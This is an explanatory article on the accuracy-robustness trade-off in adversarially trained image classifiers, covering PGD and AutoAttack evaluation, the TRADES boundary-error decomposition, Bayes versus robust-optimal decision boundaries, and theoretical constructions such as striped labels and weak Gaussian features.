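# The accuracy-robustness trade-off in image classifiers: the Bayes decision boundary account and the TRADES KL regulariser

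## What do natural accuracy and robust accuracy measure?

An image classifier assigns each image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations with many adjustable numbers, called weights, set by training on labelled examples. Such a network can label ordinary photographs almost without error and still fail when someone alters them by amounts too small to notice. Networks can be trained to resist many of these alterations, but they then usually make more mistakes on unaltered images. This loss of accuracy is called the accuracy-robustness trade-off.

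The cause of the trade-off is disputed. One account attributes it to the data, since the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on ordinary images may not be the one that best withstands tampering. Other accounts attribute it to a shortage of training images or to the training methods. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) took the trade-off as given and built TRADES, a training method with a setting that controls how much ordinary accuracy to give up. All of these arguments rely on two measurements, natural accuracy and robust accuracy.

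### From pixels to probabilities

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. Most experiments on the trade-off use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). Each image measures 32 by 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, green and blue value between 0 and 255. That makes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually divide by 255 so they run from 0 to 1. An image is then one point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the decision boundary is the set of points where its prediction changes from one class to another.

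The network turns the 3,072 numbers into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes, and the prediction is the class with the largest. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training also needs a measure of how wrong a prediction is, usually the cross-entropy loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 2.41 if the third is. Training lowers the average loss over the training images rather than the number of mistakes, because that number changes in jumps and doesn't show which way to adjust the weights.

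A related quantity compares two whole probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the classes. The KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler) is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $p$ and $q$ are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. If $p$ puts all its weight on the correct class, the KL divergence equals the cross-entropy of $q$.

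### Small changes and the two errors

An adversarial perturbation is a small change $\delta$ to an image $x$, chosen to make the classifier wrong. Its size is usually measured by the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change in any single pixel value. A perturbation radius of ε = 8/255 limits the change in each of the image's 3,072 values to 8 steps up or down on the 0–255 scale, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. The attacker can change every value by the full 8 steps at once.

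*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, uses perturbation limits of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Researchers chose these limits so that an image's true class should stay the same anywhere within them. Croce and colleagues consider this kind of robustness necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker might also rotate an image or shift its colours.

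Let $c(x)$ be the class that a classifier predicts for $x$, and let $(X, Y)$ be a random image with its correct label. The natural error and the robust error are

$$R_{\text{nat}} = \Pr[\,c(X) \neq Y\,]$$

$$R_{\text{rob}} = \Pr[\,\text{some } X' \text{ with } \|X' - X\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ has } c(X') \neq Y\,]$$

Natural accuracy is $1 - R_{\text{nat}}$, and many papers call it clean or standard accuracy. Robust accuracy is $1 - R_{\text{rob}}$. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 test images correctly, but for 40 of those 90, some permitted change to the image makes the classifier wrong. Its natural accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%.

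Robust error is always at least as large as natural error, because the unaltered image is itself one of the permitted versions $X'$. Every mistake on an unaltered image therefore also counts as a robust mistake. At ε = 0 the two errors are equal.

Because robust accuracy can't exceed natural accuracy, a robust accuracy of 90% guarantees a natural accuracy of at least 90%, and a classifier with perfect robust accuracy would also be perfect on unaltered images. The definitions therefore don't put the two aims in conflict. Any conflict must come from the images, the networks or the way people train them.

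### The lowest natural error possible

Some images could belong to more than one class. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) includes a photograph that looks like a cat but could equally show the back of a dog. Suppose that an input belongs to class A 70% of the time and to class B otherwise. A classifier that always answers A is wrong 30% of the time, and one that always answers B is wrong 70% of the time. One that answers at random, choosing A with 70% probability and B with 30%, is wrong 42% of the time.

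The Bayes classifier picks the most probable class at every input, here A, and no classifier has a lower natural error. What remains is the Bayes error:

$$R^*_{\text{nat}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,1 - \max_k \Pr(Y = k \mid X)\,\big]$$

If half of all inputs were like the one above and the rest had labels that were certain, the Bayes error would be 15%. This error is a property of the data, not of any network. Nobody knows the class probabilities for real photographs, so researchers can only estimate or bound the Bayes error.

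This formula does not include the radius ε. The Bayes classifier is optimal for unperturbed images, but this does not guarantee that it classifies nearby points correctly. The robust-optimal classifier, which has the lowest robust error at a given radius, may therefore differ from the Bayes classifier.

### Projected gradient descent

Testing every permitted version of a CIFAR-10 image to find out whether a network is robust there is infeasible, because most of the image's 3,072 values can each take 17 levels. Researchers instead search for a permitted version that the network misclassifies, and the standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the basis of both attack and defence. PGD changes the image to raise the loss while keeping the network's weights fixed, whereas training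 changes the weights to lower the loss on fixed images.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. Its sign shows, for each value, whether an increase or a decrease would raise the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step size α in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the permitted region: return any value that has strayed more than ε from the original to the limit, and keep all values within the valid range.
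5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times.

In symbols, with weights θ, loss $L$ and Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Suppose the red value of 120 from the earlier example has a random start at 125 and moves in steps of 2. If the gradient is positive for the first two steps, the value goes to 127 and then to 129, and the projection returns it to 128. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of length ε from the original image.

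PGD follows the gradient of the loss, so it may stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested for this by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The runs ended at different points, but with very similar losses and no outliers. From this, the team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss. The conjecture was reasonable for the networks they examined but proved unreliable for some later defences.

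### Training against the attack

Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that even this change does little harm. In practice, each training step runs PGD on every image in a batch against the current weights, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images under their original labels. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps of size 2 within a radius of 8, with both sizes on the 0–255 pixel scale. The unaltered image has no term of its own in this objective and counts only as one point in the region that the inner search covers.

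The mathematical justification for the procedure is Danskin's theorem, which implies that a small step against the loss gradient at the worst perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold here, because common network components are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied on the observation that the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily.

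The results of adversarial training depend a good deal on how it is done. Networks trained on FGSM images at a large radius fitted that narrow set of perturbations and had no resistance to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes predicted one class for every image, although the same networks learned the task well from unaltered images. Robustness seems to need larger networks, and it also needs more computation. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than natural training.

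### Why a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound

A successful attack on an image shows that the classifier is not robust there, but when an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. The share of test images still classified correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues point out that computing the true value is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient method is known. Certification gives a lower bound by proving, for particular images, that no permitted change can alter the prediction. This bound is often very loose because many robust images cannot be certified. RobustBench reports only the results of attacks, on the ground that their bounds are usually much tighter.

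How tight the bound is depends on the attack. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network looks robust only because its gradients no longer guide the attack. One CIFAR-10 model had an apparent robust accuracy of 79.67% under a gradient attack using cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under a broader set of attacks.

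That broader set is AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy and halves its own step size when progress stalls;
- the same search with a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which rescaling the logits cannot affect;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's output scores and no gradients.

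The first three are white-box attacks, which use the network's inner workings, while Square Attack is black-box. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models. The robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' model fell comparatively little, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

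AutoAttack is still the standard test, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, but measured robust accuracy still depends on the attack used. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports a robust accuracy of 48.4% under 100-step PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack for the same ImageNet classifier. Even the lower figure is only an upper bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy, so RobustBench also accepts results from other attacks and lists them when they are lower.

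### Eight points on CIFAR-10

Zhang and colleagues trained a wide residual network, a common design with many parallel channels in each layer, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and it reached 95.29% natural accuracy. They compared TRADES with the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, which had 87.30% natural accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under 20-step PGD at ε = 0.031 (8/255 rounded down).

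The robust figure is less certain, for the reasons above. Mądry and colleagues had reported 45.8% for their model, also after 20 steps but with larger ones. The natural figures are more reliable. Mądry and colleagues found nearly the same gap, 95.2% against 87.3%, and when Zhang and colleagues reran the method on their own network, it reached only 85.49%. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) also found that natural accuracy declined as the adversary used in training got stronger, and *VanillaBench* (2026) still reports a gap for recent robust classifiers.

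The difference looks larger in error rates than in accuracies. The naturally trained network misclassified 4.71% of the unaltered test images, while the adversarially trained one misclassified 12.70%, nearly three times as many. This happened even though the region covered by adversarial training included every unaltered training image, with the same label.

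## Why can the most accurate classifier be easy to attack?

The Bayes classifier labels each input separately, but robust error also depends on nearby points, because an attacker can move an input to any of them. According to the Bayes decision boundary account, the boundary with the lowest natural error therefore lies too close to many inputs, and the most robust boundary lies elsewhere. If this account is right, even a perfect training method with unlimited images could not avoid the trade-off.

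### Natural error plus boundary error

A classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may misclassify the unaltered image, in which case the attacker has nothing left to do. Or it may classify the image correctly but give a different answer somewhere within ε, which means that its decision boundary passes within ε of the image. Zhang and colleagues named the probability of this second kind of failure the boundary error:

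$$R_{\text{bdy}} = \Pr[\,c(X) = Y \text{ and some } X' \text{ with } \|X' - X\| \le \varepsilon \text{ has } c(X') \neq c(X)\,]$$

Robust error is exactly the sum of natural error and boundary error. To prove it, take any robust mistake, that is, an input $X$ with label $Y$ for which some permitted $X'$ has $c(X') \neq Y$. If $c(X) \neq Y$, the input is a natural mistake. If $c(X) = Y$, then $c(X') \neq c(X)$, and the input counts towards the boundary error. Conversely, every input of either kind is a robust mistake, and no input is of both kinds. The probabilities therefore add up:

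$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues has a natural error of about 13% and, judging by its accuracy under AutoAttack, a boundary error of at least 43%. Most of its robust error therefore comes from images that it classifies correctly until someone alters them.

*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) uses a slightly different second term: the probability that an attacker can change the prediction, whether or not it was originally correct. This probability depends only on the classifier and the images, so estimating it requires no labels. The paper proves that the sum of this probability and the classifier's excess natural error is between one and two times the amount by which its robust error exceeds the Bayes error.

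The exact decomposition also limits how much accuracy the Bayes account can explain. Write $c^*$ for the Bayes classifier and $c_\varepsilon$ for the robust-optimal one. The robust error of $c_\varepsilon$ is no higher than that of $c^*$, and rearranging the two sums gives

$$R_{\text{nat}}(c_\varepsilon) - R_{\text{nat}}(c^*) \;\le\; R_{\text{bdy}}(c^*) - R_{\text{bdy}}(c_\varepsilon)$$

The extra natural error of the robust-optimal classifier therefore cannot exceed the boundary error of the Bayes classifier. If the Bayes boundary is more than ε away from nearly every image, the account predicts almost no trade-off.

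### Labels that alternate in stripes

Zhang and colleagues constructed an example in which the most accurate classifier can be attacked at every input. The inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their labels alternate on stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.1, inputs from 0 to 0.1 are negative, those from 0.1 to 0.2 are positive, and so on. The label is certain at every point, so the Bayes classifier has a natural error of 0. But every point lies within ε of a stripe with the opposite label, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can always change the prediction, and the boundary error and robust error are both 1.

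A classifier that labels every input positive has no decision boundary, so it has no boundary error. It is wrong on half the inputs, with or without an attack, so its natural and robust errors are both 1/2.

No classifier has a lower robust error than this. Pair each point $x$ in a negative stripe with the point $x + \varepsilon$ in the positive stripe to its right. To be robustly correct at $x$, a classifier must output "negative" everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, including at $x + \varepsilon$, where the correct label is "positive". It can therefore be robustly correct at no more than one point of each pair, so its robust error is at least 1/2.

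The example depends heavily on the width of the stripes. When the width $w$ is greater than $2\varepsilon$, the attacker can change the Bayes prediction only within $\varepsilon$ of an edge, so the robust error of the Bayes classifier is roughly $2\varepsilon/w$. This is about 67% at $w = 3\varepsilon$, which is still worse than the constant classifier, but only 2% at $w = 100\varepsilon$.

When the stripes are at least $4\varepsilon$ wide, the trade-off disappears. No classifier can be robustly correct on two points with different labels that are $2\varepsilon$ apart or less, because some point lies within $\varepsilon$ of both. Pairing up the points on either side of each edge shows that no classifier has a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier, even though an attacker can still defeat the Bayes classifier on about a quarter of inputs when the stripes are $8\varepsilon$ wide. A large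 boundary error therefore leads to a trade-off only if another classifier reduces boundary error by more than it increases natural error.

### A boundary that moves

In the striped example the robust-optimal classifier gives up its boundary altogether. More often the boundary only shifts. Suppose that the inputs are single numbers, and that a classifier answers "positive" above a threshold $c$ and "negative" below it. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the densities of the two classes, each multiplied by the share of inputs in that class. An attacker can make the classifier wrong on positive inputs up to $c + \varepsilon$ and on negative inputs down to $c - \varepsilon$, so

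$$R_{\text{rob}}(c) = \int_{-\infty}^{c+\varepsilon} p_1(x)\,dx + \int_{c-\varepsilon}^{\infty} p_0(x)\,dx$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition that Frank (2024), in *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier*, uses to find robust-optimal boundaries:

$$p_1(c + \varepsilon) = p_0(c - \varepsilon)$$

At ε = 0 this becomes $p_1(c) = p_0(c)$, the condition for the Bayes boundary. The Bayes classifier compares the two classes at the same point, while the robust-optimal classifier compares them at two points 2ε apart.

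For classes with a normal (Gaussian) distribution, the solution is simple. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, studied two classes with means $+\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same spread in every direction, with variance 1. The attacker may move an input by up to ε in ordinary straight-line distance (the ℓ2 norm), where ε is smaller than the length of μ. If a share π of the inputs is positive, a robust-optimal classifier answers "positive" when

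$$x^\top \mu \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\mu\|}\right) > \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

This is the Bayes rule for two classes whose means lie ε closer to the midpoint between them.

In their proof, Dobriban and colleagues first showed that, for every classifier, there is one with a flat boundary that does at least as well on both natural and robust error. They used the known result that, among all regions with the same probability under a normal distribution, a half-space gains the least probability when it expands by ε in every direction. They then found the best flat boundary. The attacker's best move against a flat boundary is to push every input straight towards it by ε. This is equivalent to moving each class mean towards the boundary by ε, so the problem becomes ordinary classification with the means closer together.

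In a one-dimensional example with means +1 and −1, 80% of inputs in the positive class, and ε = 0.5, the Bayes threshold is $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln(0.2/0.8) \approx -0.69$. Moving each mean toward zero by ε, to ±0.5, doubles the threshold to −1.39.

| | Bayes threshold (−0.69) | Robust-optimal threshold (−1.39) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 11.2% | 13.7% |
| Boundary error | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| Robust error | 20.8% | 18.6% |

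This shift in the threshold lowers natural accuracy by 2.5 percentage points and raises robust accuracy by 2.2 points. The two classes are equally dense at the Bayes threshold, but the effect of a small shift on robust accuracy depends on their densities at the ends of the attacker's reach. With the Bayes threshold, positive inputs are vulnerable up to −0.19 and negative inputs from −1.19 upward. Positive inputs are twice as dense at −0.19 as negative inputs are at −1.19, so lowering the threshold slightly protects two positive inputs for every negative input it exposes. The added natural errors all fall on the smaller class, whose natural error rises from 38% to 65%. Even a classifier that always answers "positive" has a robust error of 20%, which is lower than the Bayes classifier's.

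If the classes are the same size, both thresholds are 0 and there is no trade-off. Attacks still raise the Bayes classifier's error from 15.9% (natural error) to 30.9% (robust error), but no other classifier has a lower robust error. The trade-off in this setting therefore comes entirely from class imbalance. Where it exists, no amount of data or computation removes it, because the theorem covers every possible classifier.

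CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so imbalance between whole classes can't explain its accuracy gap. Other features of the data can have a similar effect. Dobriban and colleagues found that when three classes lie in a row, the robust-optimal classifier may never predict the middle class, even at that class's centre. They also found that a small change in the data can make the optimum jump from one arrangement to another.

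Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) showed in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* that two balanced classes can also produce a trade-off when the attacker works in the ℓ∞ norm. Suppose the class means are (1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5), the variance is 1 in each coordinate, and ε is 0.25. The Bayes classifier gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second. An ℓ∞ attacker can shift both coordinates by 0.25, which leaves effective means of 0.75 and 0.25, so the robust-optimal classifier gives the first coordinate three times the weight of the second. This tilts the boundary and raises natural error from 13.2% to 13.4%. When the coordinates are independent, the two classifiers agree only if every coordinate that separates the classes does so by the same amount, and by at least ε. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues consider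 such symmetry unimaginable in practice.

Sometimes several classifiers share the lowest robust error but differ in natural error. In one of Frank's examples, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the chance of a positive label is 25% below zero and 75% above it. For ε = 0.2, every threshold between −0.2 and 0.2 has a robust error of 40%. A threshold of 0 has a natural error of 25%, which is the Bayes error, while a threshold of 0.2 has a natural error of 30%. Training for robust error alone could produce either threshold, even though the second is five points less accurate on natural inputs and no more robust.

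### How far does the boundary move?

Real images don't follow normal distributions, so a general account needs bounds that hold for other data. The strongest ones so far come from Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*. They measured the Hausdorff distance between the region that the Bayes classifier assigns to one class and the region that a robust-optimal classifier assigns to it. This is the greatest distance from any point of either region to the nearest point of the other. Within any bounded part of the input space, they proved that

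- the distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth;
- the distance is at most a constant times √ε if the boundary is only Lipschitz, which means that it may have corners but no infinitely sharp spikes.

An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so at ε = 0.031 this expression is about 0.999, nearly the full range of a pixel value. The new rates don't weaken as $d$ grows.

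The boundary can move farther at a corner because cutting off the corner shortens the boundary. For small $\varepsilon$, boundary error is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the length of the boundary, with each stretch weighted by the density of inputs along it. In two dimensions, rounding off a corner at a scale $r$ shortens the boundary by a length proportional to $r$, which reduces boundary error by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon r$. In Morris and colleagues' example, the rounding also adds natural error proportional to $r^3$, because the area cut off grows with $r^2$ and the difference between the class densities there grows with $r$. The sum of the two errors is smallest when $r$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Their calculation is heuristic, but it suggests that the $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ bound can't be improved in general.

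These bounds concern distance, and a further step turns them into natural error. The excess natural error of any classifier is the difference between the two class densities, added up over the region where it disagrees with the Bayes classifier:

$$R_{\text{nat}}(c_\varepsilon) - R_{\text{nat}}(c^*) = \int_{c_\varepsilon \neq c^*} |p_1(x) - p_0(x)|\,dx$$

On the Bayes boundary the difference is zero. Morris and colleagues assume that the densities change at a limited rate near the boundary, so at a distance $s$ from it the difference is at most $Ls$ for some constant $L$. If the boundary has area $A$ and moves by at most $D$, the excess error on each side is at most about

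$$A \int_0^D L s\,ds = \tfrac{1}{2} A L D^2$$

The excess natural error is of order ε² when $D$ is of order ε, and at most of order ε when $D$ is of order √ε. For a single corner in two dimensions, the excess is only about $\varepsilon^{3/2}$, because the boundary moves by √ε only near the tip.

Results for normal distributions agree with the smooth case. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved that, for two balanced normal classes and an ℓ∞ attacker, the gap in natural error is at most of order ε², and generally of exactly that order when the coordinates are independent. The gap also shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart. In the one-dimensional example, the extra natural error of the robust-optimal threshold similarly falls from 2.5 percentage points to about 0.04 when ε falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

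For small ε and smooth boundaries, attacks reduce robust accuracy far more than choosing a robust classifier reduces natural accuracy. Zhang, Peng and Yang calculated how far the lowest possible robust error can lie above the Bayes error, even with complete knowledge of the data distribution. In the worst case, this gap is proportional to ε when the class probabilities vary smoothly and few inputs are ambiguous. For rougher data, it shrinks more slowly than ε as ε decreases.

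The bounds hold only under certain conditions, and they don't rule out the eight-point drop in natural accuracy that adversarial training causes on CIFAR-10.

The first condition is that training can choose any classifier. A network with a limited architecture may not contain the robust-optimal classifier, or anything close to it. The second condition concerns the constants, which depend on the data. They grow when the two class densities separate slowly on either side of the Bayes boundary, which leaves a wide band of ambiguous inputs. In the striped example, the stripes shrink along with ε, so the dataset is different at every radius and no single constant covers them all. For any fixed set of stripes, the trade-off vanishes once ε is below a quarter of their width. Whether 8/255 is small in this sense depends on how close images of different classes are to each other.

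The bounds also assume complete knowledge of the data distribution. Morris and colleagues have a version for finite samples, but the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $d$, up to about $\varepsilon^{-3d}$. The mildest requirement, for boundaries with corners, is about $\varepsilon^{-1.5d}$, which at the dimension and radius of CIFAR-10 is roughly $10^{6900}$ images. The training set has 50,000. The theorem assumes that both classes occur throughout the input region, whereas photographs fill only a tiny part of pixel space, so this figure is a poor guide to how many images are really necessary. Still, no existing image dataset is large enough for the guarantee to apply.

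### Is a changed prediction always a mistake?

One objection to the striped example is that robust error can penalise a classifier for a correct label. Suppose ε is 0.1 and an attacker moves a negative input from 0.08 to 0.12. The Bayes classifier now labels it positive, which counts as a failure under robust error even though every input at 0.12 is positive.

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that the apparent trade-off results only from how adversarial error is defined. They proposed judging a classifier against a reference classifier, such as human vision. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if the classifier agrees with the reference on the original input and the perturbation changes the classifier's answer but not the reference's. They proved that if the reference is a Bayes classifier, every classifier that minimises natural error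 plus any multiple of this new adversarial error is also a Bayes classifier.

Much of this result follows directly from the new definition. The attacker may use only perturbations that leave the reference classifier's answer unchanged, so a classifier identical to the reference can never fail. If the reference is the Bayes classifier, it has the lowest natural error and no adversarial error. In both the striped and the Gaussian example, the attacks that succeeded against the Bayes classifier now count as legitimate changes of class, but the theorem doesn't make any classifier harder to attack. If the reference differs from the Bayes classifier, the trade-off returns, because the Bayes classifier minimises natural error while the reference minimises adversarial error.

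Suggala and colleagues also examined the usual definition. Their objective can be written as $R_{\text{nat}} + w R_{\text{bdy}}$, where $w$ is a weight, and it equals robust error when $w = 1$. They found that the minimisers are Bayes classifiers, whatever the weight, if some Bayes classifier satisfies a margin condition, meaning that its prediction almost never changes within ε of an input. To check this, they generated 100,000 points in two squares separated by a gap of 2. The label was positive with probability 70% in one square and 30% in the other, so the Bayes error was 30%. Linear classifiers trained for robustness kept a natural error of 30% up to ε = 1, half the width of the gap. Beyond that radius, natural error could rise, but only when the weight on robustness was large.

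They also proved that without the margin condition, the minimisers stop being Bayes classifiers once the weight $w$ is large enough, though the weight required can be greater than 1. Two balanced normal classes violate the margin condition at every radius, yet the Bayes classifier still has the lowest robust error, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary to avoid a trade-off in robust error. In the one-dimensional example with balanced classes and ε = 0.5, a constant classifier does better than the Bayes classifier when $w$ exceeds about 2.3.

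Ordinary training can still produce a vulnerable classifier under the new definition. Natural error depends only on inputs that actually occur, so a Bayes classifier can label all other inputs arbitrarily. Suggala and colleagues considered data confined to a few of many dimensions. They proved that ordinary training by gradient descent can reach the lowest possible natural error while the classifier's adversarial error, by their own definition, is at least 95%. The classifier fails because training leaves random weights on the unused dimensions, which an attacker can exploit without changing the true class.

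*Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) specifies what the classifier should do away from the data. The paper's neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier wherever inputs occur, and elsewhere gives the Bayes prediction for the nearest point where they do. This classifier's boundary therefore runs midway between the two classes wherever empty space separates them.

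Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri object that the usual definition of robustness applies one radius to all inputs. A large radius forces mistakes where the classes are close together, while a small one requires too little robustness where they are far apart. Their definition instead gives each input its own region, made up of the points closer to that input than to any input for which the Bayes classifier predicts the other class. Over these regions, their classifier's robust accuracy equals the accuracy of the Bayes classifier, so there is no trade-off. No other classifier with that accuracy can be robust over regions that are strictly larger for every input. A method that predicts the majority label among the nearest training examples converges to this ideal as the training set grows, provided that the number of neighbours used grows faster than the logarithm of the number of examples.

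This weakens the guarantee for inputs near the other class. If such an input lies at a distance $s$ from the other class, its region extends only $s/2$ in that direction. An attacker who can move the input by up to ε can push it out of the region when ε > $s/2$.

One practical defence of the fixed-radius definition is that it needs only the label of the original input. The alternative checks each altered input against its own true label, so it needs a true label for every altered version that the attacker might produce, and no image dataset contains these. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019) noted this advantage of the fixed-radius definition in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, but they preferred the alternative because under the fixed-radius definition even the true labelling rule can have a robust error of 100%. This happens, for instance, when the label depends on whether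 a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, since flipping any bit changes the label. The fixed-radius definition also works when labels are partly random and no true labelling rule exists.

Using the true labels doesn't make robust learning easy, either. Suppose that two bits are always equal in the data and that the label copies one of them. A learner can't tell from any set of examples which bit the label copies. An attacker can flip one bit so that the two disagree, and Gourdeau and colleagues showed that any learner must then have an error of at least 1/2 for one of the two possible rules.

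Another reply is that the classifier should recover the true label of the original input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) describes this reading, in which the altered input is a corrupted copy. If someone tampers with a photograph of a truck, the system's owner still wants to know that a truck was in front of the camera, even if the altered image looks more like a car. On this reading, the Bayes classifier in the striped example does fail, because the tampering has destroyed the information it relied on. The best remaining option is to give the same answer for every input.

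Fixed-radius error gives little useful guidance at very large radii. If the attacker can turn any input into any other, a constant classifier has the lowest fixed-radius error, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) points out, whereas checking against the true label of the altered input still favours the true rule. Benchmarks avoid the problem by choosing radii at which an image's class should not change. If the class does stay the same, both definitions count the same mistakes, and Suggala and colleagues' objection no longer applies. But the Bayes boundary is then more than ε away from the images, so the Bayes account has no boundary error left to explain.

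## Can useful but fragile features force the trade-off?

The Bayes account has to explain why the most accurate boundary would run close to most images. Tsipras and colleagues suggested that much of the information about an image's class may lie in many features, each so faint that a small perturbation can reverse it. A feature is any number computed from the image, such as the brightness of one pixel or a score for how furry a texture looks. A classifier that combines the faint features is more accurate than one that ignores them, but easier to attack.

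### One strong feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a dataset with this property. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has $d + 1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The strong feature $x_1$ equals the label with probability $p$, for example 95%. The $d$ weak features, for example 10,000 of them, are independent given the label and normally distributed, with variance 1 and a mean of $+\eta$ or $-\eta$ that has the same sign as the label. If $\eta$ is 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

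Averaging makes the weak features far more useful. The average of all $d$ still has mean $\eta y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.01. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong feature.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ radius of $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$ can subtract $2\eta y$ from every weak feature. This moves their mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, so their average has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time. The attacker can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore has a natural and a robust accuracy of 95%.

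### Why no classifier can have both

Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's natural accuracy on this data is at least $1 - \delta$, its robust accuracy at $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

The proof relies on the shift giving the weak features of one class exactly the distribution they have in the other. If a positive input has a correct strong feature, then after the shift its strong feature indicates "positive" and its weak features indicate "negative". An unaltered negative input with an incorrect strong feature has the same distribution. The classifier therefore labels both kinds of input "positive" at the same rate, so its accuracy on the attacked inputs equals its error rate on the unaltered ones.

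Let $a$ be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose strong feature is correct, and $b$ its error rate on those whose strong feature is incorrect. Then

$$R_{\text{nat}} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b, \qquad 1 - R_{\text{rob}} \le p\,b + (1-p)\,a$$

Multiplying the natural error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $p\,b + \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,a$. Because $p$ is at least 1/2, this is at least as large as the bound on robust accuracy, which proves the theorem.

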